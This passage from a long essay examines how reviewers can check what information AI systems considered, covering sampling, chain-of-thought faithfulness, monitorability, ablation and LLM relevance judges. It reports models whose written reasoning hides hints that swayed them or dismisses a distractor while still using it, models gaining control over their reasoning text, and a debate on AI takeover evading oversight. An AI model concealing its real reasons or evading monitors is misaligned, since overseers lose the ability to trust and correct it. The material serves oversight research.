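Showing that a system missed very little is much harder. If the sample of 500 contains no relevant records, the discarded material could still contain about 60, and recall could be as low as 30%. To be 95% confident that recall is at least 75%, the reviewer would have to read about 2,800 of the 10,000 records without finding any relevant ones. If one of the 10,000 records is crucial, a sample of 500 has a 5% chance of including it.

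A lenient reviewer can also greatly inflate the estimate. Suppose the reviewer correctly identifies the 5 relevant records but also accepts 1% of the irrelevant ones. That adds 5 false finds to the 5 real ones, so the estimate of missed records doubles to 200. If the reviewer wrongly accepted 5%, as one TREC-4 assessor did, they would accept about 30 records in total, and estimated recall would fall from 20% to 4%. Most of TREC's rejected documents were harder to dismiss than randomly chosen ones, so the error in a real sample might be smaller. Since the reviewer will accept only a handful of records, a second person can check all of them.

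Sampling can't reveal a consideration that isn't in the collection. If nobody asked the asthma patient whether anyone else was at home, a reviewer could read the entire chart and never learn that the patient was alone. Sampling also can't reveal a risk nobody has thought of or a treatment no record mentions.

### Thoughts the AI doesn't have

Some AI safety researchers hope to oversee advanced systems by reading their reasoning, either in what they write or in their internal workings. In *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) argues that this would miss the most serious danger. Overseers would look for thoughts about killing people, but an AI could kill people as a side effect of some huge project without thinking about them at all. Wentworth compares this to the Hawaii chaff flower, which died out because people were building nearby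 and paid it no attention. To raise the alarm, an overseer would have to work out the consequences of a very complicated plan without being able to rely on the AI's thoughts.

Several researchers disagreed in the comments. Buck Shlegeris replied that people will be watching for an AI that tries to take power. If they don't notice one, he argued, the most likely reason is that the AI was trying to keep them from noticing, so it must have thought about them. Wentworth answered that a sufficiently capable AI wouldn't need to worry about human resistance, just as someone who knows which official to persuade can ignore a small protest.

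Rohin Shah doubted this for any AI that people can still switch off. Such an AI would have to reject easy plans that would expose it, such as asking for more resources. It would need a reason to reject them, and overseers might be able to see that reason in its thinking or in the training that taught it to do so. Kaj Sotala argued that people influence the world so much that any capable planner would consider them at some stage.

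These replies are fairly persuasive about a takeover, because people would be an obstacle to it, but they don't help with ordinary omissions. A chatbot advising an asthma patient has no need to outwit anyone, and it can overlook the pCO2 without any suspicious reasoning.

Shlegeris also proposed asking the AI whether people would be happy with the results of its plan. Wentworth objected that people might not ask, and that nobody knew how to train a model to answer from its own understanding of the world instead of producing text that suited the question. Wentworth's main objection was that overseers wouldn't know what to ask, and that a question about whether they would be happy leaves out harms they would never notice.

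Ramana Kumar expected people to ask, and complained that the post mixed strong and weak arguments against oversight. He noted that researchers were already working on the second problem under the name "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to report what it knows. Wentworth agreed that people would use a good solution if someone found one.

Leo Gao pointed out that a method for eliciting an AI's knowledge would reveal a terrible side effect of its plan if the AI knew about it and didn't care, but not if the AI hadn't realised it would happen. In everyday work, too, asking a chatbot what else might matter can bring out a fact it had and didn't mention, but not the fact that a patient is alone at home if nobody has told it.

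The title of Wentworth's post overstates the problem, because an overseer can think of what the AI missed. For example, a doctor who knows that pCO2 matters in an asthma attack can notice that an answer ignores it. A narrower claim survives the objections, which is that an overseer needs knowledge from outside an AI's reasoning to spot what it should have considered, because the reasoning shows only what it did consider.

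That knowledge could come from another AI. A commenter, William_S, suggested rewarding a system for writing critiques that convince people they would be unhappy with a plan. The commenter expected that such a system might also talk people out of good plans, so something more would be needed, such as a debate between systems. A critique helps only if it raises something the first system missed, but it does give the overseer a specific consideration to judge, and the STAIRS lawyers were good at judging the documents they were shown.

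## Can a reviewer see which information the model used?

An AI's written reasoning may not show everything the AI considered, because it can use information without mentioning it. The reasoning can also include information that the AI didn't use.

The information available to a model comes from the prompt, the documents it retrieved, and its training. A reviewer can see which information the model mentions by reading its answer and written reasoning. But a reviewer can't tell from a single output whether a piece of information changed the answer, because that depends on how the model would have answered without it.

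Suppose a patient's chart records a penicillin allergy and a chatbot recommends a different antibiotic. It might cite the allergy even though it recommends that drug to everyone. Or it might avoid penicillin because of the allergy but say it chose the other drug for convenience. A reviewer who relied on the explanation would be wrong in both cases about whether the allergy affected the recommendation.

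A model can also take a fact into account without changing its answer. If the asthma patient's pCO2 had been reassuring, a careful doctor would have read it and might have given the same advice as without it. Deleting the reading would then leave the advice unchanged, but replacing it with a dangerous one would change it. So a reviewer testing whether a model responds to a fact should try changing the fact as well as removing it.

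### Citations

Citations are the easiest evidence to check, because the reviewer can open the source and see whether it supports the claim. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people do this for four AI search engines. About 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied, but citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences. These rates are probably out of date because the systems are old. The gap between them still matters, because a reviewer who checks only the citations will miss sentences that have none.

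Even a perfect citation shows only that a source supports the answer. A chatbot that learned in training that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937 may find and cite a web page with that date, even though it would have given the same answer without the page. If a reviewer changed the date on the page to 1936 and the chatbot still answered 1937, the answer probably didn't come from the page.

A model can cite a document without having been given its text. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to reason about how the court would rule. They also gave it a list of the precedents the court had cited, without their text, and asked it to cite them where they supported its argument. A precedent in the model's answer is therefore no evidence that the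 model had consulted it, and at best the model remembered something about the case from training.

The model also cited paragraphs from the facts. Raina and colleagues compared these with the paragraphs the court had cited, using F1, which combines precision and recall. F1 was between 0.51 and 0.53. This corresponds to an overlap of roughly 0.35, about the same as between two human assessors judging relevance. But the comparison covers only the grounds that the model and the court stated, and either list may differ from what decided the outcome.

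### Planting a hint in the question

Models that reason in writing before they answer produce a "chain of thought", which looks like a record of what they used. Researchers test whether it is an accurate one by planting a piece of information whose effect they can measure. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used this procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
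3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. In those cases only, check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

A model's faithfulness rate is the share of influenced cases in which its reasoning acknowledges the hint. The best-known experiment of this kind is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues. In that experiment, Young reports, the rate was only 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. When reinforcement learning made a model exploit hints more often, the model mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

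Young used 498 questions to test 12 models that anyone can download. The table leaves out a sixth kind of hint, which only reordered the options. One set of rates comes from Claude Sonnet 4 acting as a judge. The other comes from a keyword search, and a panel of three language models decided the cases where the search found nothing.

| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged (Claude) | Acknowledged (keywords and panel) |
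|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained it from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

With Claude as the judge, the overall faithfulness rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models were not reliably more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the 39% in the earlier experiment. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the model may have changed in the meantime. A faithfulness rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model.

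The verdict on the professor hint depends heavily on the judge. A keyword search counts any mention of the professor, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The two methods can disagree when a model's reasoning mentions the professor's opinion, works through the problem, and reaches the professor's answer for other stated reasons. Young reports that agreement between classifiers on these hints was as low as a kappa of 0.06, close to chance. Judging whether a text shows that a model used a fact seems no easier than judging whether the fact is relevant.

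Some reasoning that leaves out the hint may also be accurate, because a model can switch answers for no particular reason and happen to choose the hinted one. Reordering the options, the weakest cue, produced only 186 switches. If 186 of the 650 switches in the table's first row were accidents, and the reasoning in those cases rightly left out the hint, the faithfulness rate for the rest would still be low, at about 50% instead of 35.5%.

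Misleading hints may be the wrong test for a reviewer checking an ordinary answer, since most of the information a model uses is helpful. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other models behave the same way, their written reasoning will often omit the helpful information that a reviewer hopes to find.

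The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies on standard benchmarks, such as a model giving the same answer to two questions that require opposite answers and changing its argument to fit. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely so.

### How far reviewers can rely on written reasoning now

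A chain of thought can be useful even when it is incomplete. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, including whether it relied on a particular hint. The monitor is usually another language model. In almost all of OpenAI's tests, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and answers, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor.

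Asking the model follow-up questions also helped, such as whether it had meaningfully used the hint to choose its answer. But monitors improved less when they saw only the model's reply, without the reasoning it wrote first. A doctor who asks a chatbot "did you take the pCO2 into account?" normally sees only the reply.

The newest models are harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and has more control over what its chain of thought contains. OpenAI's system card includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) of how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing any reasoning. The institute expressed difficulty as a length of time, which was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

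A model that doesn't need written steps can use a fact without leaving any record of it. AISI also found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than Sol's and contained more phrases with no clear meaning, though people could generally follow it.

The trend may continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening. Google DeepMind found monitoring its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models" but the model's reasoning still legible and informative, as quoted by Davies and Bearman (2026) in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*.

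Davies and Bearman describe three ways in which readable reasoning can mislead, each of which needs its own test:

- The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. Hint experiments can detect this.
- The model may need to write something in order to compute the answer, while the words don't describe the computation. Researchers can delete or corrupt parts of the text and see whether performance falls as it should.
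- The model may encode information in its choice of words. If a paraphrase with the same meaning makes the model perform worse, the exact wording was doing some of the work.

According to Davies and Bearman, no leading developer reports results from a full set of such tests.

#### When the reasoning is hidden

Most reviewers can't read the raw reasoning. Developers often withhold it, partly because competitors could train their own models on it and partly because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Users may get a summary instead, or nothing. In Raina and colleagues' human rights study, OpenAI never exposed the raw reasoning, and the summary was empty in 50%, 20% or 7% of cases, depending on the prompt. The researchers were still billed for an average of about 1,700 to 3,550 tokens (pieces of words) of hidden reasoning per case. AISI found that up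 to 80% of Astra's summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks.

The final answer is a poor substitute for the reasoning text. In Young's experiment, a keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they had recognised. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the prompt asked for one answer, and a short reply would not need to mention the hint. Either way, someone who read only the answers would have missed most of the hints' influence.

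### Removing a source

A reviewer who can run the model again doesn't have to rely on its account of itself. Ablation means removing a source and measuring how the output changes. Let f(S) be the probability that the model gives its original answer when it sees the set of sources S. The score of a source s is then

f(all) − f(all without s)

The hint experiments and the asthma study both rely on this kind of comparison.

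This method fails when sources repeat each other. Suppose notes A and B on a chart both record the penicillin allergy, and the model's original answer was to avoid penicillin.

| Notes the model sees | Probability of avoiding penicillin |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 |
| A only | 0.95 |
| B only | 0.95 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

Removing only note A or only note B changes nothing because the other is still there, so each scores zero. Removing both lowers the probability by 0.85. A reviewer who tested one note at a time would conclude that the model had ignored the allergy.

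The opposite error occurs when facts matter only in combination. Suppose a model recommends hospital with probability 0.9 if its input includes both the raised pCO2 and the low peak flow, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Removing either reading lowers the probability by 0.8, so each scores 0.8. The scores add up to 1.6, twice the 0.8 drop from removing both.

ContextCite, a method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues published in 2024, deals with repetition by removing many random combinations of sources. It records how likely the model is to produce its original response each time, then fits a weighted sum that predicts this likelihood from which sources were present. A source's weight is its score. In the allergy example, if each note is present half of the time, the fitted weight is the average effect of adding that note. Adding A raises the probability by 0.85 when B is absent and by nothing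 when B is present, so A's weight is 0.425, and so is B's. (ContextCite works with log-odds instead of probabilities, which changes the numbers but not the principle.)

Repetition still dilutes the scores. If *n* notes record the allergy, adding one of them matters only when all the others are absent, so each note's weight is

0.85 × (1/2)^(n − 1)

With five notes, that is about 0.05. ContextCite also pushes small weights to zero to keep its list of sources short, so a fact that appears all over a chart could drop off the list. The remedy is to simultaneously remove all the notes that record the allergy. That works well, but somebody first has to find them, including any that record it in different words, and the STAIRS lawyers were bad at that kind of search.

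Ablation also takes many runs when a reviewer sees only the model's answers, not their probabilities. In the asthma study, the error rates with and without the measurements were 13 in 16 and 15 in 16. If the true rates differed by that much, a reviewer would need about 54 runs of each version for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Testing 30 items on a chart one at a time would therefore take almost 1,700 runs. Developers and auditors could do this for a sample of cases, but a doctor with a patient waiting would not have time.

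Editing the prompt also can't remove a fact that the model learned in training. If a chatbot would have assumed something about a patient anyway, removing the note that confirms it will not change the answer. Ablation then correctly shows that the note made no difference, even though the fact itself may have decided the answer. A high score shows only that the information affected the answer, and a reviewer still has to judge whether it should have.

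### Does a trace help the person checking?

A trace is an account of the steps a system claims to have taken, such as finding sources and checking them against the request. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models as overseers, with no human overseers for comparison. Each overseer saw a request for a restaurant that met several criteria, some customer reviews, and an assistant's recommendation, which it had to accept or reject. In each of the 19 compliance tasks, the recommendation either met every criterion or violated exactly one. When there was a violation, the overseer could always see a review that showed it.

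The researchers varied only the trace and the labels on the reviews. Every overseer judged every task at four levels of detail: no trace, a short summary, a detailed walkthrough, and a detailed walkthrough with an added claim to have double-checked the criterion that the bad recommendation violated. Overseers caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations at every level, despite the worry that an impressive trace would make them careless.

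Instead, the more detailed traces made them reject good recommendations. When the reviews didn't indicate which restaurant they described, false alarms rose from 39% with no trace to 60% with a detailed one. Signal detection theory separates an overseer's ability to tell good from bad, d′, from its readiness to reject, *c*. If H is the share of bad recommendations it rejects, F is the share of good ones it rejects, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

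d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

With the most elaborate trace, overseers were only slightly better at telling good work from bad than with no trace (d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68), but they were more suspicious (*c* fell from −0.94 to −1.58). Chen and colleagues calculate that a missed error would have to be about 15 times as bad as a false alarm for the detailed trace to be worth having.

About 60% of the reasons for the false alarms were that the overseer couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. Labelling the reviews eliminated that complaint and cut false alarms sharply, but false alarms still rose with more detailed traces in three of the five models. They changed little in the two Claude models. Qwen3-next-80b was the most affected. It was about as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it correctly accepted one, so its confidence couldn't be used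 to identify mistaken rejections.

These results come from one easy kind of task, in which the evidence of each violation was on the screen. They don't show whether a trace can hide an error that takes effort to find. The traces were also templates written for the experiment, not records of what a model had done. And a person might react differently, by trusting a long trace or not reading it.

Research suggests that explanations can make people trust an AI too much. Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people work with an AI on tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews and answering law-school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. But Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that people solving mazes relied less on the AI's wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's route easy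 to check.

The maze result suggests that a trace should help when it makes checking easier, for instance by pointing to the line of a chart that contains the pCO2. The reviewer can then confirm in seconds that the reading is there and that the model reported it correctly. But a trace can't make it easier to check whether the reading influenced the advice, because the reviewer still has to run the model again with a different reading.

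## Does considering the right information go with reaching the right answer?

A reviewer who can't judge an AI's answer directly can check what information the AI considered. This helps them judge whether the answer is right only if AIs that consider the right information are right more often. If they aren't, the check could still be useful, because people often want the relevant facts considered whatever the outcome. But it could also lead a reviewer to approve a wrong answer because the information behind it looks right.

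When researchers add or remove information and check whether accuracy changes, they find a clear connection between considering the right information and reaching the right answer. They find hardly any connection when they rate the reasoning behind single answers and check whether the better-rated ones are more often correct.

### Removing irrelevant sentences

In *MedPAIR*, Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) gave 36 physician trainees multiple-choice questions about patients, each described in an average of 21 sentences. The trainees chose an answer and then labelled each sentence as highly relevant, of low relevance or irrelevant. The researchers decided each label by majority vote and ended up with 1,300 questions.

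The researchers then compared the trainees' choices with those of language models. GPT-4o labelled the sentences under the same instructions. For three open models, they used ContextCite to score how much each sentence influenced the answer, and took as many top-scoring sentences as the trainees had marked highly relevant. Finally, they gave GPT-4o only the sentences that the trainees or a model had selected. The accuracy changes below are averages over the four sources of questions, weighted by size.

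| Who selected the sentences | Match with trainees | Change in GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees | – | +12.3 points |
| GPT-4o | 47.7% | +8.4 points |
| Qwen-72B | 44.9% | +7.9 points |
| Llama-70B | 65.9% | +5.5 points |

The fourth model, Qwen-14B, matched the trainees on 56.2% of sentences. These match rates aren't corrected for chance. If the trainees marked half of a description's sentences, a random selection of the same size would match about half of theirs, so some of the models may have done no better than chance.

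Removing the sentences the trainees thought unimportant raised GPT-4o's accuracy from about 61% to 73%. But of the three models compared, Llama-70B made the choices closest to the trainees', and its selection was the least useful. With only three models, this may be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to assume that the selection most like a person's is the best.

The 12-point gain probably overstates how much human judgment of relevance helps. The trainees labelled the sentences after choosing an answer, and the researchers kept only the labels from trainees who had chosen correctly, fewer than half of the labels collected. The selected sentences were therefore ones that looked important to someone with the right answer in mind, and they may have hinted at it. A reviewer who doesn't know the answer couldn't select sentences this way. The gain was also very uneven. On the hardest questions,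 which had ten options, accuracy rose from 16.4% to 41.2% with the trainees' selection. It rose almost as much with Llama-70B's or Qwen-72B's selection, so much of that improvement may have come from shortening the text.

Removing sentences also turned some correct answers into wrong ones. This happened to between 2.1% and 6.5% of GPT-4o's correct answers, depending on the source of the questions, and to as many as 18.5% of Qwen-14B's. Hao and colleagues see this as a sign that the models had relied on information people consider irrelevant. But the trainees may have discarded something useful. They often discarded sentences about allergies, travel or smoking, which don't matter in most cases but occasionally determine the answer.

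### Adding irrelevant details

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) recounts a 2023 finding that irrelevant details made language models worse at school mathematics. Newer models have the same weakness. In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) added either a remark about someone else's illness or a medical word used in a non-medical sense to medical questions, which lowered accuracy by up to 17.9%. Neither medical training nor letting the models look up documents helped.

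In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) generated many irrelevant sentences for each question and kept the one that pushed a reference model furthest towards a wrong answer. One such sentence, "The patient's aunt mentioned that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers," changed a model's answer from smudge cells to teardrop cells. Adding a single sentence lowered nine open models' accuracy by between 19 and 32 percentage points. Two PhD students in a medical field checked 100 of the questions and found none in which the added sentence changed the correct answer.

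In its written reasoning, the model called the parrot a red herring, then used it as a clue anyway. A reviewer who read that the model had dismissed the parrot would have been wrongly reassured. Telling models to ignore irrelevant information made almost no difference. But when the researchers stopped four models from attending to the added sentence, average accuracy rose from 40.8% to 64.4%, close to what it was without that sentence. This is strong evidence that using the wrong information caused the wrong answers.

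In *Wrong and More Confident*, a red herring lowered accuracy on a graduate economics exam by about 12 points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. Models that reason before answering lost 11 points and those with no reasoning mode lost 14, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. When models were asked to explain their answers, the share of answers with correct reasoning fell from 58% to 46%, and the share that were correct fell from 62% to 49%. Good reasoning and right answers declined together, but the grader could detect this only because it had a worked solution to compare with.

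Irrelevant details do the most harm when they look relevant. In the mathematics problems of *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), filler without numbers had no measurable effect. Clauses that continued the story with matching characters and units did about twice as much harm as other filler containing a number, at least when models reasoned step by step. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference across 11 benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 when they added a random document, and to 48.0 when they added text written to resemble the question. A reviewer is probably also most likely to mistake such text for relevant information.

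More reasoning doesn't reliably lead to the right answer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes models that considered a simple answer partway through their reasoning and then went back to the distracting details. However, when a trivial question resembled a famous puzzle, adding distractions tended to raise accuracy, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognise.

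Lee and colleagues also tried rewarding a model during training for identifying the helpful information. With the misleading text present, a small model's average score was 24.6 before training, 31.5 after training that rewarded only correct answers, and 33.4 after training that also rewarded identifying the helpful information. Most of the improvement came from rewarding correct answers, and the additional reward helped a little more.

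### Right answers from the wrong facts

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used computer-generated arithmetic problems that, unlike most questions, come with a complete list of the facts a solution needs. A program could therefore check every step of a model's written working. In one problem, each manatee has 21 salivary glands and each salt marsh has 21 manatees. A solution could use the wrong fact, the number of manatees instead of the number of glands, and still get the right total because both numbers are 21.

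The researchers trained very small models, about the size of GPT-2 from 2019, on correct working. On problems like those in training, right answers almost always came with valid working. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any the models had trained on, 31.6% of the right answers came with invalid working. More than half of these invalid solutions had no errors of form or arithmetic and were invalid only because a step used the wrong quantities. Some of the right answers were probably luck, since always answering zero would score about 15%. Still, using the right facts was least closely tied to reaching the right answer on unfamiliar problems, where a reviewer is least able to check the answer directly.

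A model can also have the right facts and combine them badly. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared how models forecast real events and used another model to rate their reasoning. GPT-5 and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash got equal ratings for extracting evidence and differed by only 0.12 points in their use of sources, but GPT-5 scored 0.95 points higher for combining the evidence. Someone who checked only what information the two models used would have missed the main difference between them.

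### Predicting a human rights court

Raina and colleagues directly compared the quality of a model's reasoning with the correctness of its answers. They had GPT-5.4 predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in each of 22 freedom-of-expression cases. Three senior law students trained in the Court's case law rated how comprehensively the model carried out each of four steps of the legal analysis, mostly on a scale from 1 to 5. The students could see the Court's own reasoning while rating.

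The model found most of the facts that the Court relied on, citing 81% to 86% of the Court's cited paragraphs that were available to the model. But it cited about 21 paragraphs per case, compared with the Court's 13, which is why its F1 score was only about 0.5. A reviewer would have found few omissions but a lot of irrelevant material.

The students' ratings were almost unrelated to whether the prediction was right. Comprehensiveness ratings averaged 4.27 for correct predictions and 4.20 for incorrect ones, and the correlation between comprehensiveness and correctness was 0.08. A prompt in which a legal expert set out the four steps raised the average rating from 3.95 to 4.45, but the model got 17 of the 22 cases right with that prompt and 18 without it.

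This is weak evidence that reasoning and correctness are unrelated. The Court had found a violation in 17 of the cases, so a program that always predicted "violation" would also have been right 77% of the time. There were few cases without a violation and the model leaned towards predicting one, so whether it was right may have depended mostly on which kind of case it was given. The correlation is based on 60 rated responses, so its margin of error is roughly −0.18 to 0.33, and the true margin is wider because the same cases appear several times.

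The ratings were also noisy. The students were usually within one point of each other, but nearly all their ratings were high, and their agreement on comprehensiveness beyond chance was only 0.09 (on a scale where 1 is perfect). If that number is taken as the reliability of one student's rating, the average of three has a reliability of

3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23

Random error in a rating limits how strongly the rating can correlate with anything else. The limit is the square root of the reliability, here about 0.48. Averaging over the four steps would raise the limit somewhat, but even a perfect relationship between reasoning and correctness could have produced only a moderate correlation in this study.

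On the other hand, the students showed hardly any sign of rating responses higher for reaching the same result as the Court, even though knowing the ruling should have tempted them to.

### Why single cases show so little

Even a useful connection between good reasoning and right answers produces a small correlation when each answer is scored as either right or wrong. Suppose half of a model's answers are well reasoned and 70% of those are right, while 60% of the badly reasoned ones are right. The correlation is about 0.10, and researchers would need around 400 answers for it to reach twice its standard error. Approving only the well-reasoned answers would raise accuracy from 65% to 70%. That improvement would be worth having across thousands of patients, but knowing that an answer was well reasoned wouldn't help much in predicting whether it was right for a particular patient.

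*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in a much larger dataset, from a tournament where people forecast geopolitical events and explained their forecasts. Human ratings of the explanations correlated at only 0.07 with the accuracy of individual forecasts, almost the same as in the court study. When the researchers averaged over each forecaster's work, the correlation was 0.40. A good forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance still looks wrong when it happens, but this kind of bad luck mostly averages out over many forecasts.

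Another problem was that the raters preferred long explanations, although length had essentially no connection with the accuracy of a forecast. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with length (measured as the square root of the word count). The researchers had a language model score the explanations for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using statistics or being overconfident, and combined these into a single score. That score had a correlation of 0.23 with accuracy on the same forecasts, about three times the correlation for the human ratings. The comparison favours the combined score, because the researchers had fitted it to data on accuracy. Still, it suggests that the explanations contained useful information that the raters missed.

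### Two ways to interpret the gap

Raina and colleagues argue that sound legal reasoning matters more than predicting the outcome. A prediction can be wrong because the case is ambiguous or the model lacks information, and appropriate reasoning is part of what makes courts legitimate in a democracy. In one of their cases, *Tergek v Türkiye*, the Court accepted that the restriction on the applicant had a legal basis because neither side disputed it, but the model never saw the parties' submissions. The model could have analysed the facts it had well and still disagreed with the Court.

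People in other fields also value the process separately from the result. *Clinical Reasoning*, an article on psychological assessment, likens judging clinicians only by the accuracy of their diagnoses to "outcome bias", which values results over the quality of the process. Under the *State Farm* test, a US court can fault an agency for ignoring an important part of a problem without deciding which rule would have been best.

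The opposing view is that reviewers' approval can't justify trust if it is unrelated to whether the answers are right. If 77% of an AI's answers are right, and reviewers approve right and wrong answers equally often, then 77% of the approved answers are right too, so approved answers are no more reliable than the rest. A patient deciding whether to go to hospital needs correct advice, however thoroughly the AI discussed the facts.

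Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different uses of the check. The first justifies requiring an AI to consider certain facts because people are owed that consideration. It doesn't justify treating a good rating as evidence that the answer is right. Reviewers treat it that way when they check the grounds because they can't judge the answer. That use requires good ratings to go with right answers, and someone has to measure whether they do.

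The experiments with distractions show that the information a model uses affects whether its answer is right. If reviewers' ratings still fail to predict correctness, the problem may be the ratings. Reviewers might reward length, for example, or overlook a step that uses the wrong fact.

Such checks may also be better at finding bad answers than at confirming good ones. When Karvetski and colleagues sorted forecasts by the combined score of their explanations, accuracy rose sharply with the score across the lowest-scoring third but hardly at all across the rest. If people's judgments of relevance work the same way, a doctor who sees that a chatbot ignored the asthma patient's pCO2 has good reason to reject its advice, but seeing the pCO2 discussed would be a much weaker reason to accept it.

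## Can AI models take over the judging of relevance?

Human judgments of relevance are expensive as well as inconsistent. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (Mohtadi and Demartini, 2026) reports that a typical TREC track needs six expert assessors working full-time for several weeks. In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), OpenAI's o3 model judged 6,554 pairs of images and texts for about six dollars. A language model that judged relevance as well as a person could check what information an AI system considered for every answer, not just for a small sample.

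LLM assessors can already rank search systems in nearly the same order as people do, unless the systems are close in quality or use a model similar to the assessor's. LLM assessors are less reliable when judging single documents. Their errors follow patterns, so averaging over many documents doesn't remove them.

### How an LLM assessor works

The prompt gives the model a query, a document and the meaning of each grade, and the model replies with a grade. UMBRELA, an open tool used in many of these studies, uses the four grades of TREC's Deep Learning track, from irrelevant through "related" to perfectly relevant. Other prompts ask for a yes or no, or for the more relevant of two documents. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) compares several such formats. Researchers usually send each document in a separate prompt, so the model's standard can't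 drift from one document to the next, as a person's does.

Researchers can test an LLM assessor in two ways. The first is to compare its grades with people's grades item by item, usually with kappa. The second is to score a set of search systems with each set of grades and compare the two rankings with Kendall's tau. Human assessors often disagree with each other on individual items but produce similar rankings of systems, so the same might be true of an LLM assessor and a human one.

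### Evidence that it works

Faggioli and colleagues ran an early comparison in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023). On documents from TREC-8, GPT-3.5 agreed with 90% of the assessors' "not relevant" verdicts but only 50% of their "relevant" ones. It did much better at ranking systems. Clarke and Dietz's *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (2024) reports a tau of 0.86 when GPT-3.5 re-judged the results of TREC's 2021 Deep Learning track.

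In *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023), Thomas and colleagues chose models and prompts by comparing the models' relevance labels with feedback from real searchers, who know what they were looking for. The resulting labels were about as good as those of TREC's assessors and much better than those of crowd workers.

They also compared the model with TREC's assessors on 3,000 query-document pairs. With one prompt, the model labelled 44% of the documents irrelevant, while the assessors had labelled 33% irrelevant. The model's labels matched the assessors' for 94% of the documents it labelled relevant and 68% of those it labelled irrelevant, which works out to a kappa of about 0.64.

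The 94% sounds better than it is, because two-thirds of the documents in the sample were relevant. The same figures imply that the model accepted 79% of the relevant documents and 10% of the irrelevant ones. At those rates, if 5% of the documents in a pool were relevant, as in some TREC collections, only about 30% of the documents the model accepted would be relevant.

UMBRELA grew out of this work. Its developers used it to score 75 entries in a 2024 TREC track on finding passages for language models to answer from. The resulting ranking had a correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.89 with the one based on human judgments, and they concluded that automatic judgments could replace manual ones. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) found that the tool did about as well with DeepSeek V3 as with the original GPT-4o, but worse with smaller models.

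More recent studies have tested specialised material. In *NORMASTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026), four auditors at Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts and three models graded the same 812 pairs of queries and legal documents. Agreement between models and auditors was only 0.32 to 0.53 (kappa). Yet ranking 15 search systems by a model's grades often gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the auditors' average grades, with a tau above 0.90. Some of the models' rankings were closer to that order than a single auditor's was, even though the auditor's own grades counted towards the average.

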